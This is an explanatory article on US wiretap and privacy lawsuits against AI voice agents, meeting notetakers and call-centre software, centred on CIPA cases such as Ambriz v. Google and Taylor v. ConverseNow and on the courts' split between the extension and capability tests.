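# Wiretap and privacy lawsuits against AI voice agents, meeting notetakers and assistants

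## How AI tools capture conversations, and what wiretap law forbids

Since 2023, people in the United States have sued companies whose AI tools answer phone calls, transcribe meetings, take medical notes or read messages. The plaintiffs allege that the tools capture what people say or write without the consent of everyone in the conversation. Most of the suits rest on the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 (CIPA), the state's wiretap law, which private individuals can enforce by suing. In October 2026, Bleicher and Landis (2026), lawyers at the firm ZwillGen, reported in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that such claims were still multiplying. They described recent cases against SoundHound, whose software answers the phone for restaurants; Granola, which makes an app that transcribes meetings; and Google, over the Gemini AI features in its email,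 chat and video-call services. They see an added risk in AI tools because the vendor, the company that makes and runs the tool, often uses the conversations to train and improve its own models.

It is harder to establish how fast the suits are growing. The largest number in circulation comes from the Alliance for Legal Fairness, which sponsored a bill to narrow CIPA. The Alliance counted about 600 CIPA lawsuits in early 2025 and 4,000 eighteen months later. *SB 690* (2026), the analysis of that bill by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, repeats these figures but attributes the increase to suits over website tracking software, so they are of little use for measuring growth in suits over AI tools.

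The evidence on lawsuits over AI tools comes from running lists kept by law firms. When Holland & Knight covered the subject in July 2025, the main target was call-centre software. By its second post, in May 2026, plaintiffs had also sued over medical notetaking and consumer messaging. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026), the third post in the series, added two suits from late July in August 2026 and concluded that the trend was accelerating. Two suits are weak evidence of acceleration, but the filings do show that a wider range of products is being targeted. Most of the firms that keep these lists defend companies, so they follow the courts closely but also have a commercial reason to stress the danger. The Holland & Knight post, for example, ends by offering the services of its privacy defence team.

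### What happens to a spoken sentence

Suppose a caller tells a restaurant's voice agent, "Send it to 14 Oak Street and put it on my card." A voice agent is software that answers or makes phone calls and speaks with people in place of a human. An AI notetaker, which is software that transcribes and summarises online meetings, handles speech in much the same way.

AI tools capture sound in different ways. The plaintiff suing SoundHound alleges that calls to a restaurant's published number go to SoundHound's servers before any human greeting plays. Notetakers typically join the meeting as an extra participant or draw the audio from the meeting platform through a software connection, according to *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*, by the law firm MoFo. Granola allegedly takes the sound from the microphone and speakers of one participant's computer instead. Wiretap law may apply as soon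 as a tool captures the sound, since both CIPA and the federal Wiretap Act cover people who use a device to acquire a conversation.

The audio then goes to the vendor's servers, where speech-recognition software turns it into text, usually while people are still talking. The timing matters in court because Section 631 of CIPA forbids reading a communication "in transit", and a live transcript is the plaintiffs' best evidence that the vendor did so.

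Next the software acts on the text. A voice agent confirms the address, takes the card number and passes the order to the kitchen. A notetaker writes a recap and a to-do list. Sometimes people listen too. ConverseNow, another restaurant vendor, says on its website that live agents may listen in to finish a complex order and to help the system learn to handle similar ones. Summarizing a finished transcript is harder to describe as reading a conversation in transit, but by then the software has already transcribed the conversation.

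The vendor may also store the audio, the transcript or both. Sections 632 and 632.7 of CIPA apply to recordings. *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, found that professionals worried most about where notetaker companies keep the data and for how long. Many notetakers also compute a voiceprint for each speaker, a numerical pattern that can identify a voice. Illinois regulates voiceprints separately.

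Last, the vendor may use the stored sentence to train its models. Section 631 forbids using information from an unlawful interception, so training can be a separate violation. Training also affects whether a court treats the vendor as an outsider to the call.

### Three sections of a 1967 law

CIPA was written when a wiretap was a physical connection to a wire. According to a timeline in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)*, the state added provisions on cellular phones in 1985, on cordless phones in 1990, and on the recording of calls from either in 1992. CIPA is a criminal law, and a first offence under any of the three sections relevant here can bring a fine of up to $2,500 or a year in county jail. Private plaintiffs sue under the same wording, so arguments about AI products often depend on how the penal code is phrased.

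California's *Penal Code section 631* packs its prohibitions into one very long sentence. Judges divide it into four clauses, and a person violates the section by doing any one of these things:

1. intentionally tapping a telegraph or telephone wire, line, cable or instrument, or making an unauthorised connection with it;
2. wilfully reading a communication, or trying to learn its contents or meaning, without the consent of all parties, while it is in transit or is leaving or reaching a place in California;
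3. using, or trying to use, information obtained in that way;
4. aiding, employing or conspiring with someone else to do any of the above.

In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that a plaintiff must prove tapping or reading before the ban on using the information applies. Plaintiffs use the ban on aiding to sue the vendor's customer, which is the business or person using the tool, such as a restaurant or meeting host.

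Federal courts have held that the ban on reading covers internet connections, but the ban on tapping does not. A plaintiff suing over a video meeting must therefore rely on the ban on reading, and show that the defendant was an outsider to the conversation who wilfully read or tried to learn its contents while the words were in transit, without the consent of every party.

Plaintiffs have less trouble with some of these elements in cases about AI voice tools than in cases about websites. "Contents" means the substance or meaning of a message, as opposed to data about it. A transcript of someone's words plainly qualifies, whereas plaintiffs in website cases often have to argue over whether browsing data does. Intent, which means that the defendant acted on purpose, is also fairly easy to allege against a company that builds a product to process phone calls. In *Taylor*, the court found it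 enough, at that early stage, that ConverseNow had tailored its software to Domino's phone system.

The phrase "in transit" in the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) is harder to apply. Federal judges in California often borrow the test from federal wiretap law, under which the defendant must acquire the communication at the same time as the parties transmit it. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (2025), a website-tracking case, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the website's operator because undisputed evidence showed that Meta, which received the data, had not read or tried to read the plaintiff's communications while they were in transit. He wrote that "the language of CIPA is a total mess" and that the Legislature would probably do best to start again. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the passage at length. A vendor that transcribes calls only after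 they end could try the same defence, but it would be hard for a vendor that advertises live transcripts to do so.

Other judges take the opposite view of their role. The California Supreme Court has directed courts to interpret CIPA in favor of greater privacy protection. In *Shah v. Fandom* (2024), another website case, a federal judge in the same district as Chhabria accepted that the law might be unwieldy for modern technology but left it to the Legislature to narrow it. Much of the disagreement in the AI cases comes from this difference over how broadly judges should read old statutory language.

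California's *Penal Code section 632* instead forbids using an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication. The plaintiff must show that the defendant did this intentionally, that the communication was confidential, and that at least one party had not consented. The words need not have been in transit. The section covers face-to-face conversations as well as phone calls, so it can apply to an app running in a doctor's office.

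California courts long disagreed about what counts as "confidential." The statute defines a communication as confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party wants it to stay between the parties, but not if the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it. Some of the state's appeal courts took this to protect people who expected that nobody would later divulge what they had said, while others took it to protect people who expected that nobody was listening in or recording. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the Supreme Court of California adopted the second reading, under which a conversation is confidential if a party to it has an objectively reasonable expectation that nobody is overhearing or recording it.

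That helps plaintiffs in AI cases, because the subject of the conversation need not be secret. A pizza order can qualify if the caller had no reason to expect a recording. Under the same test, an obvious precaution for companies is to announce the recording at the start. The plaintiff in the SoundHound case disputes whether such an announcement also covers an unnamed AI company that keeps the audio for its own purposes.

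Courts generally presume that internet communications, including emails, chats and texts, are not confidential, partly because a written message is a record that the recipient can pass on. This reasoning is weaker for speech, which leaves no record unless someone makes one. The presumption also does not hold where a company has promised privacy. In a case over Flo, an app that tracks women's reproductive health, a jury found that Meta had intentionally eavesdropped on or recorded users' confidential communications, after Flo had promised not to disclose their health information. The case did not involve AI, but it is a rare Section 632 claim that reached a verdict.

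Section 632.7 drops the confidentiality requirement. As published by FindLaw, it forbids anyone to intercept or receive a call and intentionally record it without the consent of all parties, if at least one of the two telephones is cellular or cordless. Saladrigas and colleagues call this a significantly lower threshold. A plaintiff who called from a mobile phone does not have to show that the call was expected to be confidential. But the section mentions only telephones, so it does not clearly cover a meeting between two laptops. The complaint against SoundHound includes a claim under Section 632.7, while the one against Granola relies on Sections 631 and 632.

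### The federal Wiretap Act

The federal Wiretap Act is part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act and applies in every state. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) makes it unlawful to intentionally intercept a communication, and the Code's *Definitions* defines intercepting as acquiring the communication's contents with a device. The Act is often weaker for plaintiffs than CIPA.

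One is consent, which CIPA requires from everyone but the federal Act usually requires from only one party. The U.S. Department of Justice says in *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, an archived page of its manual on criminal law, that consent may be express or implied. If a host switches on a notetaker in a meeting with eight guests, the host's consent alone will normally satisfy the Act.

The crime-tort exception removes that defence when someone intercepts a communication in order to commit a crime or a tort, meaning a civil wrong. In *Caro v. Weintraub* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York held that the wrongful act must be independent of the recording itself. Plaintiffs suing the notetaker company Otter try to meet that standard by arguing that the later use of their conversations to train Otter's models was a separate wrong, committed for profit. The complaint against Granola relies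 partly on the alleged violation of CIPA, which looks much closer to what *Caro* ruled out, though the decision does not bind courts in California.

The other reason is the ordinary-course exception, which is part of the definition of a device. Telephone equipment does not count as a device when a provider of communication services uses it in the ordinary course of its business, and without a device there is no interception. A vendor relying on this exception must show that it is such a provider and that what it did with the call was part of its ordinary business. CIPA has a similar exception for public utilities and telephone companies when they act to build, maintain or run their services.

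### Why it matters who the vendor is

Under Section 631, a person who records their own conversation is not wiretapping it. The rule goes back to *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), in which a California appeal court rejected a claim against a man who had recorded his own phone call and later played the tape to other people. The court reasoned that each party to a call knows the other is listening, and that only a third party can listen secretly.

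*Ribas v. Clark* (1985) shows a limit of the rule. A woman asked someone to listen in on a call with her ex-husband, who sued the listener. The Supreme Court of California allowed the claim. It distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from relaying it live to an "unannounced second auditor", which it said could be a person or a mechanical device.

An AI vendor can resemble either of these defendants. If SoundHound's software is only the restaurant's tape recorder, the restaurant is recording its own call and the Section 631 claim against SoundHound fails. If SoundHound is a separate company listening in, it is in the same position as the listener in *Ribas*. Courts have split between two tests. Under the extension test, a vendor is part of its customer unless it uses the data for its own purposes. Under the capability test, a vendor is an outsider if it is able to use the data that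 way, whether or not it does. This is why complaints quote vendors' privacy policies so heavily. Bleicher and Landis point out that the plaintiff suing SoundHound uses the company's own statements about improving its services as evidence that it is a third party.

The rule does not protect parties under every section. Section 632 has no exception for a participant who records in secret; it exempts only an individual whom all the parties know to be overhearing or recording. In *Smith v. LoanMe, Inc.* (2021), the Supreme Court of California held that Section 632.7 also applies to parties. The decision was unanimous, Courthouse News reported, and concerned a plaintiff's complaint that a lender had recorded an 18-second call. A vendor that persuades a judge to treat it as part of the restaurant has therefore answered the Section 631 claim but must still answer the claims about recording, which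 the restaurant may also face.

The federal Act lets a party to a communication intercept it unless the crime-tort exception applies. Whether the vendor counts as a party matters less under federal law, because an outsider can rely on the customer's consent.

### The sums at stake

Under California Penal Code section 637.2, a person injured by a CIPA violation can recover $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater. They need not have suffered actual damages.

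Take a vendor that recorded 100,000 calls without valid consent:

100,000 calls × $5,000 = $500 million

The number of calls is plausible. ConverseNow says on its website that it handles millions of conversations a month, though these come from 43 states, not just California.

Under the federal Act, by contrast, a court may award the largest of three amounts, according to the text of the damages section on Justia: the plaintiff's actual damages plus the violator's profits, $100 for each day of violation, or $10,000. If each of the 100,000 calls came from a different person, awards of $10,000 each would total $1 billion. But the word "may" allows the judge to refuse to award damages.

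Such totals can shrink a great deal before judgment. In *Flanagan* the jury awarded $5,000 for each of 24 recorded calls, a total of $120,000, plus $1.2 million in punitive damages. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2002) reports that the trial judge struck out the punitive damages and cut the rest to a single $5,000. An appeal court then decided that only two of the calls were confidential and raised the award to $10,000, before the Supreme Court of California sent the case back for a fresh decision under its own test. When that court described the damages section in 2002, it mentioned $5,000 without the words "per violation", which are in the text today, so a judge might now find it harder to reduce 24 calls to one award.

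Settlements reduce the totals further. The Alliance for Legal Fairness cites an analysis of 64 healthcare-related CIPA class actions in which each class member recovered $17.67 on average and the lawyers' fees averaged more than $2 million per case. At that rate, 100,000 callers would share about $1.8 million, roughly a third of one per cent of the $500 million in the example. The figure is only a rough guide, because the Alliance wanted to show that these suits do little for consumers and healthcare cases may not be typical. Still, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that businesses in the website cases generally settle in haste because the possible liability is so large.

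California amended CIPA in September 2026, but CalMatters' *SB 690* (2026) describes the amendment as a law about pen registers, which log data such as the numbers dialled but not what people say.

### What the rulings so far decide

Almost all the rulings in the AI cases concern a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case early. The judge looks only at the complaint, assumes that its factual claims are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour and decides whether the claim is plausible. That takes more than a "sheer possibility" that the defendant broke the law but much less than proof. A company that loses the motion must keep defending the suit, but the court has not found that it did anything wrong. A plaintiff who loses can often file an amended complaint, since federal courts in California should allow one unless no further facts could repair the claim. Courts consider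 evidence later, at summary judgment, where *Eating Recovery Center* ended, or at trial, as in the Flo case.

In federal court the plaintiff also needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. This applies even though CIPA allows plaintiffs to recover $5,000 without actual damages, so a person may have a good claim under California law but no right to bring it in federal court. In July 2026 a federal court dismissed the complaint about Gemini on this ground because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that the software had accessed. They have since amended the complaint. State courts can be less strict about standing. Bleicher and Landis think this is probably why the plaintiff suing SoundHound filed in a California state court and left out a federal Wiretap Act claim, which could have let the company move the case to federal court.

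Most of the suits are proposed class actions, in which one or a few people sue on behalf of many. A judge must approve the class before the case can decide the others' claims, and the plaintiffs must persuade the judge that the main questions have the same answers for everyone in the class. Consent can make that difficult, because one caller may have heard a recorded notice that another didn't, and a regular customer may have known that the voice was software. Without an approved class, the vendor in the example faces a claim for $5,000 from each person who sues over a single call, and the other callers would have to bring their own suits.

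## Google's call-centre software: is the vendor an outside listener?

Misael Ambriz of Napa County, California, phoned Verizon's customer service several times, most recently in about January 2023. A virtual agent answered, and he asked it to transfer him to a person. In October 2023 he sued Google rather than Verizon, alleging that Google had supplied the virtual agent and that its software kept listening after the transfer. *Ambriz v. Google* is a leading case on whether an AI vendor is an outsider to its client's calls. Saladrigas and colleagues place it at the head of a line of call-centre suits.

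### What the software did on the calls

The product is Google Cloud Contact Center AI, which Google sells to businesses that take customer calls. The plaintiff's complaint, *Ambriz v. Google, LLC* (Bursor & Fisher, 2023), describes it largely from Google's own web pages and an explanatory video. Callers may first reach a virtual agent, which doesn't identify itself as Google's. If they ask for a human, the software transfers the call along with a transcript of the conversation so far. A component that Google calls a session manager then transcribes the conversation between the caller and the human agent live, works out what the caller wants, and shows the agent relevant articles, step-by-step guidance and suggested answers called "smart replies". Google's listed price for this kind of help was three cents a minute.

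The transfer from the virtual agent to a human is important to Ambriz's theory. Someone talking to a virtual agent may well realise that software is processing the conversation, even without knowing whose. Ambriz argues in the complaint that callers expect to be alone with the human agent after the transfer, because that is why they asked for one.

Ambriz alleged that neither Verizon nor Google told him that Google was listening to, recording or analysing his calls. He did not allege that Verizon failed to disclose its own recording. MediaPost's *Google Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant* reports that Google relied on this omission in its first motion to dismiss, arguing that Ambriz had consented to recording and that it made no difference whose software was used.

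### The tape recorder and the telephone company

In the same motion, Google called its product "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder". The comparison comes from *Rogers v. Ulrich*, a 1975 decision that a man who tapes his own phone call has not wiretapped it. Google argued that if Verizon may tape its own calls, it may also use another company's software to record and analyse them.

Ambriz's complaint had tried to pre-empt this argument. Unlike the maker of a tape recorder, who never receives the tape, Google allegedly needs access to the conversation itself to advise the agent. The complaint also alleged that Google's terms of service allow it to train AI models on a business client's data if the client agrees, whether or not the caller does.

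In June 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in *Ambriz v. Google, LLC* without deciding whether Google was an outside listener or had only supplied a tool, like a tape recorder. She relied on CIPA's exemption for telephone companies, which also covers their agents. Ambriz's lawyer had conceded that Verizon was a telephone company. Lin found that Google was Verizon's agent because the complaint described it as dealing with Verizon's customers on Verizon's behalf, and she counted customer service as part of operating Verizon's business. Ambriz argued that the exemption should cover only wiretapping that a phone company needs to do, but Lin found no such limit in the text. She doubted that he could fix the complaint but allowed him to amend it.

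The new complaint, filed in July 2024, added six plaintiffs who alleged that Google had eavesdropped on their calls to Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, according to MediaPost's *Google Sued Over AI-Powered Assistant, Again*. Unlike Verizon, none of these businesses is a phone company. Google moved to dismiss again, and this time Lin had to decide whether Google was an outside listener.

### The 2025 ruling

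On 10 February 2025 Lin denied the motion. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) reviews Google's defences to the Section 631 claim, three of which she quickly rejected. Google argued that its software had done the alleged listening and that software is not a "person". She answered that a corporation is a person and had acted through its technology. Google also said the plaintiffs had not shown that it read anything in transit, but they had alleged live transcription and live analysis of what callers wanted. Finally, Google argued that the law's reference to telephone wires might not cover the plaintiffs' calls because they had not said what kind of phone they used. Lin replied that the statute also covers telephone "instruments" and that every smartphone contains a telephone.

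She also let Ambriz pursue a claim under Section 637.5, a part of CIPA that protects cable and satellite television subscribers from being recorded in their homes. He had called Verizon from home, and other courts had already treated Verizon as a cable or satellite television company.

Google's main defence was that it was not a third party. Lin rejected this by adopting the capability test. She inferred that Google could use the calls for itself from a clause in its terms that allowed training with a client's permission. MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant* reports that she found it "illogical" that Google would reserve a right to do something it could not do.

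According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), Google objected that it did not train its models on this data unless the client agreed, and that the plaintiffs had not alleged that it had done so. Google also said that its contracts prohibited such use. Lin answered that a contractual prohibition does not remove Google's ability to use the data, as summarised in National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025).

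The ruling found only that the plaintiffs had a plausible case, not that Google had trained a model on anyone's call.

### Where the two tests come from

Both tests grew out of lawsuits over websites. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced their history in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, the later case about a restaurant voice agent. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), Noom used FullStory's software to replay visitors' keystrokes, mouse clicks and scrolling. FullStory stored the recordings on its servers, but the plaintiffs had not alleged that it used them for its own purposes. The judge therefore compared FullStory's product to the tape recorder in *Rogers* and treated FullStory as an extension of Noom.

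*Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) concerned similar software. The judge rejected the extension test and asked instead whether the vendor was capable of using the recordings for another purpose.

The case for the extension test starts from what *Rogers* already permits. If a business rents recording software instead of buying a machine, and the software company does nothing with the recordings except hand them over, it is hard to say what extra privacy the caller has lost. The capability test could also count many ordinary hosting arrangements as outside listening, because most companies that store other people's data could use it if they chose to. That is an uncomfortable result under a criminal statute, where one would expect guilt to depend on what a company did.

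*Javier* argues against the extension test from the wording of Section 631, which has separate clauses on reading and on use. Under the test, a vendor that reads a conversation is a third party only if it also uses what it reads. Any vendor that violated the ban on reading would then also have violated the ban on use, making the clause on use redundant. Lin found this persuasive. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws* quotes her reasoning that the Legislature had put a use requirement in one clause, so judges should not add it to the others.

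This is a good argument, but the overlap it identifies arises only for vendors that one party has hired. A stranger who taps a phone line is a third party whatever they plan to do with the conversation, so in that case the two clauses still cover different conduct, even under the extension test.

*Javier* also relied on *Ribas v. Clark*, the 1985 case about the person who listened in on a call at a woman's request. The California Supreme Court objected to the "unannounced second auditor" as such, without asking why the listener was there or what the listener later did with the information. It reasoned that secret monitoring takes away a speaker's "right to control the nature and extent of the firsthand dissemination" of their words, which implies that the harm is complete once an outsider hears the call.

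But if the listener's plans are irrelevant, it is not obvious why its capabilities should matter either. Some judges go further and ask only whether the vendor is a separate company, as in *Saleh v. Nike* (2021). The judge in *Taylor* found that approach less helpful. It would turn almost any outside supplier into an eavesdropper and leave *Rogers* with little effect. The capability test is best understood as a compromise between the two old cases, because an AI vendor that holds the conversation can often use it, unlike a tape recorder's manufacturer, which can't do anything with the tape.

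### One vendor, two contracts

A hypothetical vendor, Larkline, transcribes calls for a pharmacy chain on its own servers. Its contract allows it to use the calls only to serve the chain.

Under the extension test, Larkline counts as part of the pharmacy, so the Section 631 claim against it should fail. A plaintiff could avoid this by plausibly alleging that Larkline broke the contract, but callers can rarely find out whether a vendor did so until it has to hand over internal documents, and the case may be dismissed before then.

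The contract protects Larkline much less under the capability test. Larkline still holds the recordings, and on Lin's reasoning, promising not to use them does not make it unable to use them. The plaintiff must still offer some facts showing that ability. In *Ambriz*, Google's terms provided those facts because they allowed training whenever a client agreed. A contract with a flat ban has no such clause for the plaintiff to quote. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, a suit over chat software used by the healthcare company Kaiser, the judge adopted the capability test in 2023 but found that the complaint alleged too few facts to meet it. The plaintiff added details of how Salesforce trained AI models on the chats, and in 2024 the judge accepted that Salesforce was a third party.

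Other judges have asked for less. In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), a case about the call-centre service Amazon Connect, a federal judge in Washington State held it against Amazon that "no evidence" showed the service was incapable of using the data for other purposes. A vendor in Larkline's position would struggle to supply such evidence on a motion to dismiss.

If the contract instead lets Larkline use the calls to improve its products, Larkline is an outsider under the capability test, even if it has never trained anything on a pharmacy call. Under the extension test, the permission alone should not be enough, because the test depends on whether Larkline has actually used the calls this way. If Larkline's privacy policy says that it does use customers' calls to improve its services, the plaintiff can quote the policy to establish that Larkline is an outsider under either test.

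Larkline is not liable merely because it is an outsider. If the callers consented to its listening, there is no violation. The judge in *Taylor* also explained that the capability to use a conversation can support a claim for tapping or reading it, but a claim under the clause on use requires actual use.

### Invoca and the other courts

The software company Invoca has lost on this question twice. Bloomberg Law's *Invoca Accused of Recording AT&T Client Calls Without Consent* (2025) reports that in *Valencia v. Invoca*, two AT&T subscribers alleged that Invoca had recorded and transcribed their calls to AT&T and used AI to analyse details such as the purpose and outcome of each call. AT&T allegedly received the results as dashboards, reports and searchable transcripts.

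Judge Hernán Vera refused to dismiss the CIPA claims on 17 November 2025. According to Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, he acknowledged the split between the tests and chose capability, but he also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged actual use. The complaint would therefore probably have survived under the extension test too, which makes *Valencia* weaker support for the capability test than *Ambriz*, where the capability alone decided the point. (Farley and Saladrigas place the case in the Southern District of California; Law360's *Martin Valencia et al v. Invoca, Inc* (2025), a docket page, lists it in the Central District.)

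Lin held in 2024 that Google was acting as Verizon's agent. Vera, by contrast, held that the AT&T subscribers had plausibly described Invoca as a third party with its own purposes "rather than a mere agent of AT&T", in the words of Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025). Plaintiffs who call a phone company therefore have a reason to allege actual use even when the judge applies the capability test, because this may help show that the vendor was not simply working for the phone company.

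Eight months earlier, in *Busby v. Invoca, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California had reached the same result for callers to the television companies DISH and DirecTV. The order is only a few pages long and does not name either test. The judge relied on allegations that Invoca was a separate company, that it had recorded conversations it took no part in, and that it claimed the right to use the calls to market and improve its own services.

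Several other federal trial judges have favoured the capability test in cases about calls. They did so in *Turner v. Nuance Communications* (2024), about software that computes callers' voiceprints, in *Tate v. VITAS Healthcare* (2025), about software that listens to a call and produces data about its purpose and resolution, and in *Taylor* (August 2025). Vendors have done better in cases about chat windows on shopping sites, such as *Byars v. Hot Topic* and *Licea v. American Eagle Outfitters* (both 2023), where the judges found no allegation that the vendor used the chats for anything except its client's benefit. In *Williams v. What If Holdings* (2022), the vendor won because the plaintiff had not alleged that it did anything with the data beyond storing it.

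This list comes from the order in *Taylor*, written by a judge who had sided with the capability test, so it may not be a neutral sample. Still, the pattern is easy to explain, because a chat vendor that only stores messages looks much like a tape recorder, while a company that sells AI has an obvious use for recorded conversations and often advertises that its product learns from them.

No appellate court appears to have chosen between the tests. All the decisions applying them come from federal trial judges, who are not bound by one another's rulings, and Farley and Saladrigas wrote in May 2026 that there were still no bright-line rules. The California Supreme Court has final authority over the meaning of California statutes, but its decision in *Ribas* dates from 1985 and did not involve a vendor. Until a higher court rules, judges in the same courthouse may disagree about whether a company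 is an outside listener or merely a tool, like a tape recorder.

### Where the case against Google stands

Google is now focusing its defence on consent. In June 2026 it moved to dismiss a third amended complaint, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). MLex's summary does not name the case, but the product and allegations match *Ambriz*. The businesses involved are now Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon. Google says all four told callers that they use third-party service providers to record and assist with customer service calls, and that it "strictly requires" its customers to make such disclosures.

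If that argument succeeds, it won't matter which test applies, because a caller who has agreed to an outside listener has no claim under Section 631. It is also stronger than Google's 2024 argument, which relied on callers knowing that someone was recording them. The judge in *Busby* rejected a similar defence. DISH had told callers that it might monitor and record calls "for quality assurance or training purposes", and he held that this did not obtain their consent to recording by Invoca. A notice that mentions outside providers comes closer to obtaining consent, but callers could still object that it did not name Google or tell them that software would analyse the conversation as they spoke.

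Google filed its last brief on the motion to dismiss in September 2026. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026) reports that Google said the plaintiffs had made "striking concessions" that doomed their CIPA claims. As of early December 2026, there was no report of a ruling.

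## Voice agents that take restaurant orders

Google's software analysed calls between callers and Verizon's human agents. A restaurant voice agent replaces the human. It greets the caller, takes the order and card number, and may finish the call before anyone at the restaurant knows about it. The vendor therefore hears everything the caller says. But it can also argue, more easily than Google could, that it can't have listened in on someone else's conversation, because the caller was talking to the vendor's own software.

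A federal judge in California considered that argument in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* in August 2025. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a newer case in state court, the caller heard a notice that the call would be recorded, which raises a question that *Taylor* did not.

### The call to Domino's

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised Eliza Taylor's account in its order. Taylor, who lives in Oakland, phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a delivery. An automated voice answered, "Thank you for calling Domino's. How can I help you today?" She placed her order and gave her name, address and credit card details, believing that she and Domino's were the only parties to the call. She alleges that the call went to the servers of ConverseNow, which recorded it, and that nobody told her.

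According to the complaint, ConverseNow's assistant gives callers a name and says it is a store employee. Taylor also quoted a clause in ConverseNow's terms that forbids restaurants from implying that ConverseNow provides, sponsors or endorses their "Customer Data". If she meant this to show that the company was hiding from callers, it is weak evidence, because the clause does not stop a restaurant from telling callers who runs its phone line.

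ConverseNow's public statements were much more useful to Taylor. The company served more than a thousand stores, and it said on its website that handling millions of calls a month made its "self-learning system" improve faster. It also said in its privacy policy that it used the information to improve its ordering platform, advertisements, products and services. Taylor argued that ConverseNow's sales depended on this improvement, and that the company was therefore using callers' conversations for its own benefit as well as for Domino's.

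Taylor filed a proposed class action in January 2025 under Sections 631 and 632 of CIPA. ConverseNow moved to dismiss it, and Judge Susan Illston denied the motion in full on 11 August. She applied the capability test and treated ConverseNow as a third party to the call. Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) points out that she relied on ConverseNow's alleged actual use of the calls as well as its capability, so Taylor might have won this point under the extension test too.

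### Can a company intercept a call that it answers?

ConverseNow denied intercepting anything and argued that Taylor had to plead specific facts about how its software worked or how the interception happened. Illston did not require a technical explanation. Taylor sufficiently alleged real-time interception by describing a call that went to ConverseNow's servers and an assistant that introduced itself "within seconds".

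This seems right, because software that answers a caller's questions must process her words while she is still on the line. ConverseNow cited several cases about online chat, but Illston found them different. In a chat case, the parties may dispute whether an outside company copied a message in transit or only after it arrived. A voice agent that holds a conversation leaves much less room for that dispute.

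ConverseNow also argued that it was a party to the calls because Domino's routed them to its servers. This argument is more serious than the order's short answer suggests. *Rogers v. Ulrich* exempts the parties to a call because each knows the other is listening. Taylor knew that something was listening, since she was answering its questions. *Ribas v. Clark* concerned a third person who listened to two others talk, whereas ConverseNow's software may have been the only listener on Taylor's call. If so, it is hard to identify a conversation between Taylor and anyone else that ConverseNow intercepted.

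Illston answered that customers who call Domino's think they are talking with Domino's, when according to the complaint ConverseNow has redirected the call. On this view, the question is whom the caller meant to reach. That fits the purpose of all-party consent, because people can't decide whether to share their words with a company they don't know is on the call.

Many businesses hire outside call centres, whose staff answer the phone in the client's name. Callers are often as mistaken as Taylor was about who employs the person on the line, yet it would be odd to call that person a wiretapper. One could distinguish ConverseNow from a call centre because it allegedly later used the conversations to improve a product it sells to other restaurants, but Illston's answer on interception does not depend on that use.

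Evidence about who forwarded the calls could also have mattered. The complaint alleges that ConverseNow "intercepts and redirects" calls, while ConverseNow said that Domino's sent them. Illston had to accept the complaint's version at this stage. If Domino's had set up the forwarding itself, ConverseNow would have looked less like an interceptor and more like a hired supplier.

The party argument also fits badly with ConverseNow's main defence, that it was merely a tool of Domino's. A company may argue both in the alternative, but presenting itself as the one talking to callers makes it seem less like a tape recorder. Even a complete win on this point would have defeated only the Section 631 claim, since Section 632 also applies to parties who record in secret.

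### Intent

Taylor argued that she did not need to show intent. Illston said this confused two questions. A vendor can be a third party if it can use a conversation for itself, whatever it plans to do, but the plaintiff must still show that the vendor meant to intercept the call. Illston borrowed the federal definition, under which an intentional act is one done "purposefully and deliberately" and not by accident or mistake.

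ConverseNow had tailored its product to Domino's phone system, so it had not recorded the calls by accident. A vendor might have a better argument if it reasonably believed that the restaurant had obtained its callers' consent. The ban on reading a communication applies only to someone who acts "willfully", and Illston did not have to decide whether a mistaken belief in consent would be a defence.

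### Pepperoni and a credit card

Section 632 protects only confidential communications. ConverseNow argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms", a line that Illston called flippant. The company relied on *Swarts v. Home Depot* (2023), in which a judge found that a shopper could not expect an online chat with a retailer to be confidential.

Taylor replied that her complaint was about her name, address and credit card information, not her choice of toppings. Illston looked up the complaint in *Swarts* and found that the shopper had asked about pending orders, products he had bought and whether he could exchange them. He had not alleged that he shared any financial information.

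Two other cases were closer to Taylor's. In *Bales v. Sierra Trading Post* (2013), a man gave his card details over the phone to customer service representatives who had not told him that the company was recording the call. In *Smith v. YETI Coolers* (2024), a payment processor took shoppers' personal and financial information and used it in a fraud-prevention tool. Both judges allowed the claims to proceed. Illston followed them, holding that Taylor had alleged a confidential communication by saying she shared this kind of information.

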